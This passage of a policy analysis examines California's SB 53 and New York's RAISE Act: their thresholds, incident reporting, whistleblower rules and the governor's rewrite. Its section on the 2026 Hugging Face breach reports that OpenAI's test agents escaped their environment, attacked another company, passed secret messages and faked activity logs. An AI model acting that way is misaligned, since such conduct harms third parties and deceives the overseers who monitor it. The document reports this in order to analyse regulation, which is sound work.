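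The single-incident requirement leaves a gap. If an unsupervised agent stole $2 million from each of a thousand businesses over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but the thefts might count as a thousand incidents, each far below the threshold. The condition about human oversight is also hard to apply. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group's espionage campaign against about thirty organizations, in which Anthropic's model did 80 to 90% of the work. If such a campaign caused a billion dollars of damage, a court would have to decide whether the humans who did the rest had exercised meaningful oversight.

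### Who owes what

The law separates large frontier developers from the rest by the $500 million revenue threshold, and it counts the revenue of affiliates too.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about each new model | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
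| Internal use of models | No duty | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Nothing materially false or misleading about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation, and a notice of rights | An anonymous internal channel for reports |
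| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row matters for smaller developers. They must report incidents and make honest statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. If a small company trained a frontier model and concealed an accident, the attorney general would need another law to fine it. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

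### Frameworks and transparency reports

A frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights, and its response to incidents. The framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

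The law lists the subjects a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. In the Assembly committee's words, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, so a company with lax thresholds can comply as fully as a cautious one. Unlike the earlier voluntary policies, the law requires the company to follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not.

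A company may also rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text appears to let a company relax a safeguard, release a model under the looser rule and publish its justification a few weeks later. Critics and investors would see the change, and that may deter some companies, but the state cannot reject it.

A company must publish the transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report can be very short, since it must include little more than the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also include the summaries shown in the table. Both can put the information in a system card, the technical document that the main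 companies already publish with a new model.

Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the attorney general, who could presumably demand the full version in an investigation, see it on request.

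### What the state receives in confidence

A company often uses its most capable models internally for months before it releases them, and a transparency report does not cover that period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. Developers must send these summaries every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

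The duty covers any assessment the company makes but sets no standard for how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a duty can encourage a company to assess its models less often or less rigorously, unless the law also sets minimum requirements. The framework's ten subjects reduce this problem a little, because a company must publish some approach to internal risk and follow it.

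A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The Assembly committee understood this as an extra duty, so the developer would still have to send the emergency office a report within 15 days. That report needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

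These documents are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general and the emergency office may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but the act does not expressly allow them to share the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because internal assessments may be the best source of information relevant to national security, and a state agency can do little to act on it. The trade associations instead worried that a state office full of such summaries would attract criminals and foreign governments, and they thought quarterly reports were unnecessary.

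### Whistleblowers

The special protection applies to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. These rules cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

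In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Most engineers are not covered employees, but they gain some protection indirectly. California's general whistleblower law already protected people who report illegal conduct, but Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that a breach of a company's own safety policy might not have counted. A large developer now violates the act if it departs from its framework, so any employee who reports this can use the general law. SB 53 does not protect outside testers and auditors, though the July version would have.

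The trade associations argued that existing law was enough and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where colleagues often disagree about what is risky. Both objections have some merit for a company writing a compliance manual. But existing law protects reports of illegal conduct, and an employee may see a serious danger even when nobody has broken a rule.

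### Supporters, opponents and absentees

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. At the September 2025 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode said that many companies had promised safety tests and transparency, and that SB 53 would be the first legislation to hold them to those promises. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action spoke in favor of CalCompute. She said Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips used to train large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. CalCompute was the least disputed part of the bill, but work on it can begin only once the Legislature funds it.

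Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list of supporters. In July 2025 it had published its own proposal for a transparency law, which called for a public safety framework, a system card for each model and whistleblower protections, with an exemption for smaller developers. SB 53 has the same basic design. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing without agreement in Washington. It also thought that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosure to compete.

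Anthropic stood to benefit from this outcome, since it already did most of what the bill required and its rivals would now have to do the same. But the argument about competition is sound regardless of who makes it. A company that publishes unflattering test results gives its competitors an advantage if they can keep theirs secret, and a voluntary promise does not prevent that.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They mainly objected that it regulated developers based on their size instead of the risk of their models, citing DeepSeek and the expert report's warning against general measures of company size. This is a reasonable criticism of the revenue threshold, although in their letter they understated the obligations smaller frontier developers would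 have. Changing that threshold alone would not cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, because a model trained for anything close to R1's reported cost would almost certainly also fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The three groups also asked that companies get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". In the enacted text, $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a fine that large for a clerical mistake is unlikely. Their concern about fixed deadlines was more practical, since a company may not understand an incident within 15 days, but the law allows it to amend its report later. The groups also raised the issue of modified models, and the act does not make clear whether a developer must report an accident involving a copy of its model that an outsider has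 substantially altered.

Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he could not speak for them. Few investors took a position either. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, supported the bill at the hearing, and one small fund supported it in writing. No venture capital firm registered as an opponent.

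### OpenAI's proposal to count other rules as compliance

In a letter to the governor dated 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The code is a voluntary document through which companies can show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. CAISI evaluates models for capabilities relevant to national security. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI.

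Lehane argued partly that a company gains nothing in safety by writing the same document for several governments. He also argued that federal agencies, unlike states, can run tests that need secret information and national security expertise. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) added that a patchwork of state rules would burden American companies while Chinese companies ignored it, and that early-stage companies often cannot afford to comply.

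Lehane is right about classified testing, which SB 53 is not meant to replace. But under the proposal, signing an agreement would have been enough, while SB 53 requires a company to do what its framework describes. A testing agreement with CAISI also does not necessarily require a public report or protect employees who speak out. If California had accepted the proposal in full, a company could have satisfied the state without meeting the SB 53 duties that neither alternative included.

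The enacted law includes a small part of the idea, for incident reporting only. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and if it breaks them, it violates the California act. Signing the EU code does not count, and neither would an agreement with CAISI alone. A company can still reuse material it wrote for the EU in its California framework.

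OpenAI's exact position on SB 53 is a little unclear. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports only that OpenAI did not support it until Newsom had signed it.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the incident rules

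In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had to report this to California only if it met at least one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident.

Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a frontier model. No injury is known, so neither provision applies, regardless of what the agents accessed and even if OpenAI lost control of them. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized counts only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeds $1 billion. The known damage was far below that amount.

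Even legislators found these thresholds confusing. At the August 2026 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars, but under the incident definition one bodily injury is enough. Her broader complaint was correct, because a model can escape, steal data and shut down a company's systems without injuring anyone.

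The remaining alternative, deception, does not require an injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena applied this test in July, they thought deception was arguable but unproven, since the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their task. In August, an independent report by METR, summarized by Mission Local, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a clear example of deception aimed at monitoring, so this condition now looks easier to meet.

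The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, a narrower exception than Mission Local suggests when it describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and as Arnold and Llerena point out, it does not seem to have designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

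The condition about increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The breach involved a cyberattack without human supervision and evasion of the developer's control, both of which are in the statutory definition. A model capable of both is arguably more likely to contribute to a catastrophe than one that is not. But Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and that the incident was a long way from mass injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing and using a model internally, which weakens the defence that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have.

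On the text alone, OpenAI may have had a duty to report, though a lawyer could argue either side. The closest thing to an official finding is a statement by Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, who said at the 10 August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Snow spoke before METR published its findings about the logs. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, told legislators that he could not give a categorical legal classification while the company was still finishing its investigation.

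### The first nine months in force

SB 53 has produced little that the public can see. The largest developers had already published frontier safety policies before it took effect. The law has mainly made the large developers' policies legally binding.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, so nobody outside the state government can tell how many have arrived. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals and descriptions of incidents every year, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a year had no accidents or only ones that fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

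In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, made the first public accusation under the act, claiming that OpenAI violated it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, who called this "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The group argued that if OpenAI found the rules unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not announce a case.

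Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, but by early October 2026 no penalty under SB 53 had been reported. That is not surprising for a law only nine months old, but it means no court has yet interpreted the law's main terms.

Even establishing which companies the law covers is difficult. Its thresholds depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model, but developers rarely publish that figure and SB 53 does not require them to, so outsiders have to estimate it. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. If she meant the compute threshold, she was probably mistaken, since by outside estimates some models had already exceeded it. A transparency report that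 included training compute, or at least whether the model exceeded the threshold, would have settled the question easily.

The threshold may soon change. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. At the August hearing, Guru raised the possibility of a lower compute threshold and said that one of the models involved in Anthropic's recent security incidents was not a frontier model.

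### Whether disclosure is enough

Wiener defended the law in 2025 as a "light touch" measure that would help innovation. He told the committee that if governments did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could stifle the industry far more than a disclosure rule would. Disclosure is also arguably a sensible first step even if stricter rules turn out to be necessary, because in 2025 no one knew which safety measures worked well enough to require by law. A published framework also lets outsiders compare companies and helps employees notice when their own company departs from its plan.

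This case is strongest for the frameworks and weakest for incident reports. A reporting system is supposed to warn the state before a catastrophe, but three of the four kinds of incident count only if somebody has already been hurt or the damage is enormous. The fourth, deception by a model, is the only one that gives early warning, and a company has to judge several disputed conditions before it knows whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that the state needs a report in order to investigate such conditions. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when these cause no harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They would also let an agency refine the rules and demand further details.

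A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is fair, since the office would learn little from reports of every stolen password, but it is a poor reason to leave out an attack that a developer's own unreleased model carried out on another company.

Other critics object that no one checks what companies disclose. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have let California start on mandatory audits and duties to prevent a loss of control. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the breach. But the company limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards and response had been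 adequate. A company can set such terms when it invites its own investigators, but a legal audit requirement could prevent that. The audits in the July version of SB 53 would not have helped here, because they would not have started until 2030.

Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible because the bill could require companies to report an event that injured no one if it had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Hugging Face and OpenAI both made the breach public within days, so a report would not have revealed it. A duty to report warning signs might have helped more, by alerting the state to the irregularities in May.

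OpenAI has moved closer to the critics' position. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would look for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise the third party's confidential ...", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The request nearly describes the Hugging Face breach. As quoted, it would require companies to watch for such conduct but does not mention telling the state about it.

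Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could create a regulatory "moat", because new competitors would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He added that the protections might be necessary anyway. Start-ups would bear these costs if the Legislature applied the duty to every frontier developer, but not if it covered only those with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 against placing such burdens on small companies.

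OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. In September, OpenAI also supported separate California bills to create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

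## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting by the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The Senate passed it 58 to 1, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The bill barred companies from releasing models that were too dangerous, which SB 53 does not do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace nearly all of it with wording from California's law. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

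### Which companies the June bill covered

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, imposed duties on "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, the same two thresholds as in SB 1047. That cost included only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. The act exempted universities for academic research.

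A spending test can cover a company that has investors but hardly any customers. For example, a start-up might raise $2 billion and spend $300 million on a training run before it sells anything. SB 53 would give that start-up only the light duties of a smaller frontier developer, while the June bill would have applied all of its duties. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) adds that a spending test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where AI developers tend to have lower revenue.

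The June bill had a separate rule for distilled models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can keep much of the larger one's ability while using far less compute, so it would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill therefore treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own compute cost more than $5 million and its capabilities were similar to the original's.

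That figure is just below the $6 million reported for DeepSeek's R1, but the rule probably would not have applied to a newcomer with that budget. A company that spent $6 million copying a rival's model would have made a frontier model, but it would not have counted as a large developer, which required spending $100 million. The rule mainly prevented a company that was already large from escaping the bill by releasing a small copy of its biggest model.

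### What the June bill required

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. The casualty threshold was higher than California's, but the harm did not have to occur in a single incident, so a court could arguably have added up many smaller losses.

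Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Both could request a nearly unredacted version. The developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. "Deploying" included most internal use of a model, which SB 1047 had also covered.

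Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, the failure of important controls, unauthorized use of a model, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not need to have hurt anyone.

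The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as court orders. Private citizens could not have sued under the act. Earlier drafts also required third-party audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the sponsors had dropped both provisions by the time the legislature passed the bill in June.

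### The ban on releasing dangerous models

The June bill prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to install safeguards appropriate for preventing such a risk. Both provisions set a limit on risk instead of letting developers write their own.

Without such a limit, a company could release a model that its own tests show can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Under a pure disclosure law, the release would be legal if the company summarized the results and followed a framework that permitted it. The public would then know about the danger but could do little about it. A fine after an attack would come too late, and even $30 million is small next to a billion dollars of damage. Many of the largest developers had also made a similar promise in Seoul, though with thresholds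 they set themselves, so the ban would have required something close to what they had already accepted in principle.

Gounardes argued by analogy, asking in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seat belt or airbags. The comparison works well for the duty to install safeguards but less well for the ban. A seat belt rule specifies which part a manufacturer must fit, but nobody could have told an AI developer in 2025 exactly what would make a model safe enough.

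The main weakness of the word "unreasonable" is the power it would have given the attorney general. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the word means. A judge would have decided that, but only after the attorney general had sued. A company planning a release can't wait for a judgment, and the threat of a lawsuit might have been enough to make it accept the attorney general's view.

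The bill also set no numerical limit on acceptable risk. If tests suggested a one in ten thousand chance that a model would help somebody kill more than 100 people within a year, two careful companies could disagree about whether to release it. They could disagree even more if the model also sped up vaccine research, because the bill did not specify whether benefits could be weighed against risks.

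Even supporters and neutral observers described the bill's standard differently from its text. *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that favours regulation, said developers must hold a model back if evaluations show an unreasonable risk. *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described a ban on models that the developer itself determines to be too risky. The bill contained neither condition, so a company that tested badly and found no such risk could still have broken the law.

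Supporters could answer that the law already requires drivers, doctors and manufacturers to take reasonable care, because no legislature can list every careless act in advance. However, courts in those fields can draw on many earlier cases and settled professional customs, and frontier developers had neither. The sponsors could have made the term clearer by presuming that a company complies if it follows a recognized testing standard, or by letting an agency issue guidance. The vagueness objection is therefore strong in close cases but much weaker in clear ones, such as when a company releases a model after its own tests show that the model gives novices working instructions for a weapon and that its safeguards fail.

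### Harm caused by somebody else

Opponents of SB 1047 had complained that a developer cannot foresee what its users will do. The June bill dealt with this directly. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as a result of the developer's activities only if:

- those activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them; and
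- a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

Suppose a man uses a model to plan how to poison a reservoir, and 200 people die. The model was a substantial factor if he could not have managed without it. The harm was preventable if an ordinary filter would have blocked his questions. It is less clear whether the attack was a *probable* consequence of releasing the model. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will attempt something terrible, but a successful mass killing is unlikely after any particular release.

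A strict reading of the rule could therefore have excluded most deliberate misuse, which was one of the main reasons for the ban. A court might have read "probable" more loosely, since a strict reading would leave little of the bill's weapons provisions. Either way, the complaint about foresight is a poor objection to this text, and supporters of the ban had more reason than developers to worry about the rule.

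### How a New York governor bargains

When New York's governor dislikes part of a bill, she has more time and more options than governors in most states, who must sign or veto it soon after it passes. The state constitution gives her ten days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays, or thirty days once the legislature is out of session, but it sets no deadline for lawmakers to send it to her. As MultiState explains, when the Senate passes a bill first, its sponsor can ask for it to be held, and by long-standing custom lawmakers wait until the governor requests it. In June 2023, for example, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements. Hochul requested the bill on 22 December and then vetoed it.

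She can also agree to sign a bill in exchange for changes. The governor and the legislature's leaders agree on a second bill, called a chapter amendment, she signs the original, and lawmakers pass the second bill in the new year. No rule obliges lawmakers to pass it, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had broken such an agreement. Hochul has used the method more than any predecessor, on roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her.

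The procedure gives the governor great influence over a bill that almost every senator supported. The sponsors must weigh a weaker law against no law, and they negotiate in private, with no committee hearing on the new text. Most of what is known about the RAISE Act negotiation comes from leaked drafts and participants' later accounts.

### The negotiation over the RAISE Act

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he gave Hochul a ready-made alternative to the RAISE Act. The legislature delivered the act to her on 9 December, and within days several news outlets had obtained her proposal. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reported that she wanted to replace the whole bill with the language of SB 53, with minimal changes. City & State (2025), a magazine on New York politics, saw a draft that did this almost word for word. The revision removed key provisions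 that the technology industry opposed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025).

A reasonable argument for copying California was that if two large states have the same rules, a company can write one framework for both, and its lawyers don't have to work out whether "critical harm" in New York means the same as "catastrophic risk" in California. But this argument supports uniform rules, not California's in particular. Bores and Gounardes had set out to pass a stronger law, and for a while neither side moved. Route Fifty reports that the governor treated her draft as a best offer, while the legislators felt unable to accept so much weakening.

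On 12 December a group of New York parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of AI chatbots and social media, urged Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. In their letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), they attacked the AI companies' "aggressive lobbying campaign" against basic safety rules. Their experience gave the appeal moral weight, but the bill would have done little about the harm they had suffered, because its threshold was 100 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, and a veto then might have looked like obeying him.

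Hochul and the legislative leaders reached a deal a week later. She had proposed California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents, starting only once an incident had definitely happened. The legislators restored their 72-hour limit, which starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also required a company's published framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, where California asks how it "approaches" the risk, and they gained a new office with broader authority than any agency has under SB 53. The deal left out the release ban and the spending test.

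Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December and explained her changes in an approval message. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of the ban, though it is less clear that her replacement solves the problem. The final law specifies in more detail which documents a company must publish, but it leaves the company to decide how safe a model has to be.

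Both camps then said they were satisfied. In the governor's press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul praised a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, while Bores claimed that New York had the strongest AI transparency law in the country. He told City & State that the deal had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the city, thanked the governor for aligning the law "largely" with California's. Berman and Oberfield, who are lawyers, thought the law did not go substantively further than SB 53. They are right about what companies must do to make a model safe, but Bores has the better case on what the state can find out and what its officials can add later.

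Lawmakers introduced the promised amendment on 6 January 2026, and the second chamber passed it on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after the December signing. The amendment postponed that date, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, so Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the June text as in force from 19 March. For eight days New York apparently had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous AI models, though there is no sign that anybody tried to enforce it.

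### The two texts compared

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, including affiliates |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
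| Distilled models | Covered if their compute cost over $5 million | No special rule |
| Harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the framework must describe how the company decides on release |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, with no need for injury if the event shows increased risk | 72 hours, with California's narrower list of incidents |
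| Internal use | Counts as deployment | Summaries of risk assessments every three months |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The sponsors lost other provisions besides the ban in the rewriting. The attorney general can no longer ask for a nearly complete copy of a company's safety protocol, and companies do not have to keep records that would let others repeat their tests. The final act also does not mention court orders, though the attorney general may be able to seek them under other state laws.

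The 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors presented as a major success, now applies to far fewer events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before the New York law was in effect, but under the June definition the breach would probably have been reportable, because the agents did something nobody had asked for and arguably gave evidence of increased risk. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment copies California's definition, so OpenAI's lawyers could make the same arguments about injury and deception as they could in California. New York officials would learn of qualifying incidents sooner than California's would, but not of many more incidents.

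Some changes made the law broader. The rewrite added a separate category for a model that escapes its developer's control, placed duties on smaller frontier developers, and halved the casualty threshold. It also added a duty to send the state regular summaries about internal use, though the ban in the June bill had applied to internal use.

### Where New York is still stricter than California

In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. They nearly are, but New York adds the words "in detail". A New York court could use those words against a company whose framework is only a brief statement of good intentions, but they are unlikely to make a lax threshold illegal.

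The larger differences are in what information the state receives and what it can do with it. Besides requiring faster incident reports, New York requires companies to get its office's agreement before submitting their summaries of internal risk on a schedule other than quarterly. In California, a company only has to notify the state of the change in writing. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, including the attorney general, while California's act expressly allows this only for incident reports. Penalties for later violations can reach $3 million in New York, compared with $1 million in California.

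California gives whistleblowers stronger protection. An engineer in New York who warns the state about a catastrophic risk has no protection under the RAISE Act and would have to rely on general employment law.

### The new office and its powers

The law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may try to play a similar role in AI.

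The office's main advantage over its Californian counterpart is the power to make rules. It may adopt any regulations needed to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that it decides would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are follow-up information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office could perhaps require reports of near misses that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident, which would restore part of what the sponsors lost. It almost certainly could not restore the release ban, because its power to add requirements covers only information.

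Companies also have reason to be wary of this power. A law that a developer supported because it resembled California's may no longer resemble it after two or three rounds of regulation. The expert group in California had advised legislators to let regulators adapt the rules as AI changed, but each change New York makes on its own moves its law further from California's, and Hochul's main argument for the rewrite was uniformity.

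Large frontier developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A company listed on a stock exchange must name only owners of 50% or more, and many listed companies have no such owner.

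The office will publish a list of registered companies. This is a practical improvement on SB 53, which leaves outsiders to guess which developers it covers. However, the list will omit any company that wrongly decides it is exempt, and the specific penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. The attorney general might also be able to seek the larger penalties, since they apply when a company fails to send the state a required document.

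The registered companies each pay a pro rata share of the office's direct and indirect costs. The act does not define the basis for these shares. If they are based on revenue, Google would pay far more than Anthropic. If they are equal, each company's bill would depend on how many others register. Either way, the office does not need a yearly grant from the legislature to hire staff.

### Preparations in 2026

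National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reports that Hochul announced early in 2026 that the office would be called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). DIGIT will also oversee other digital laws. On 21 September she named Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was the office's first full-time employee, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, though other department staff were already working on the law.

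On the same day, Hochul said she was considering additions to the law, including a "kill switch", which Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes as an emergency mechanism to isolate or shut down an advanced model that acts out of control. Nine months after removing the strongest safety requirement from the bill, she was considering a measure from SB 1047 that even the June bill had left out. She had not published a text, so it is unclear whether the measure would affect copies of a model outside the developer's control, which was the hard question in California.

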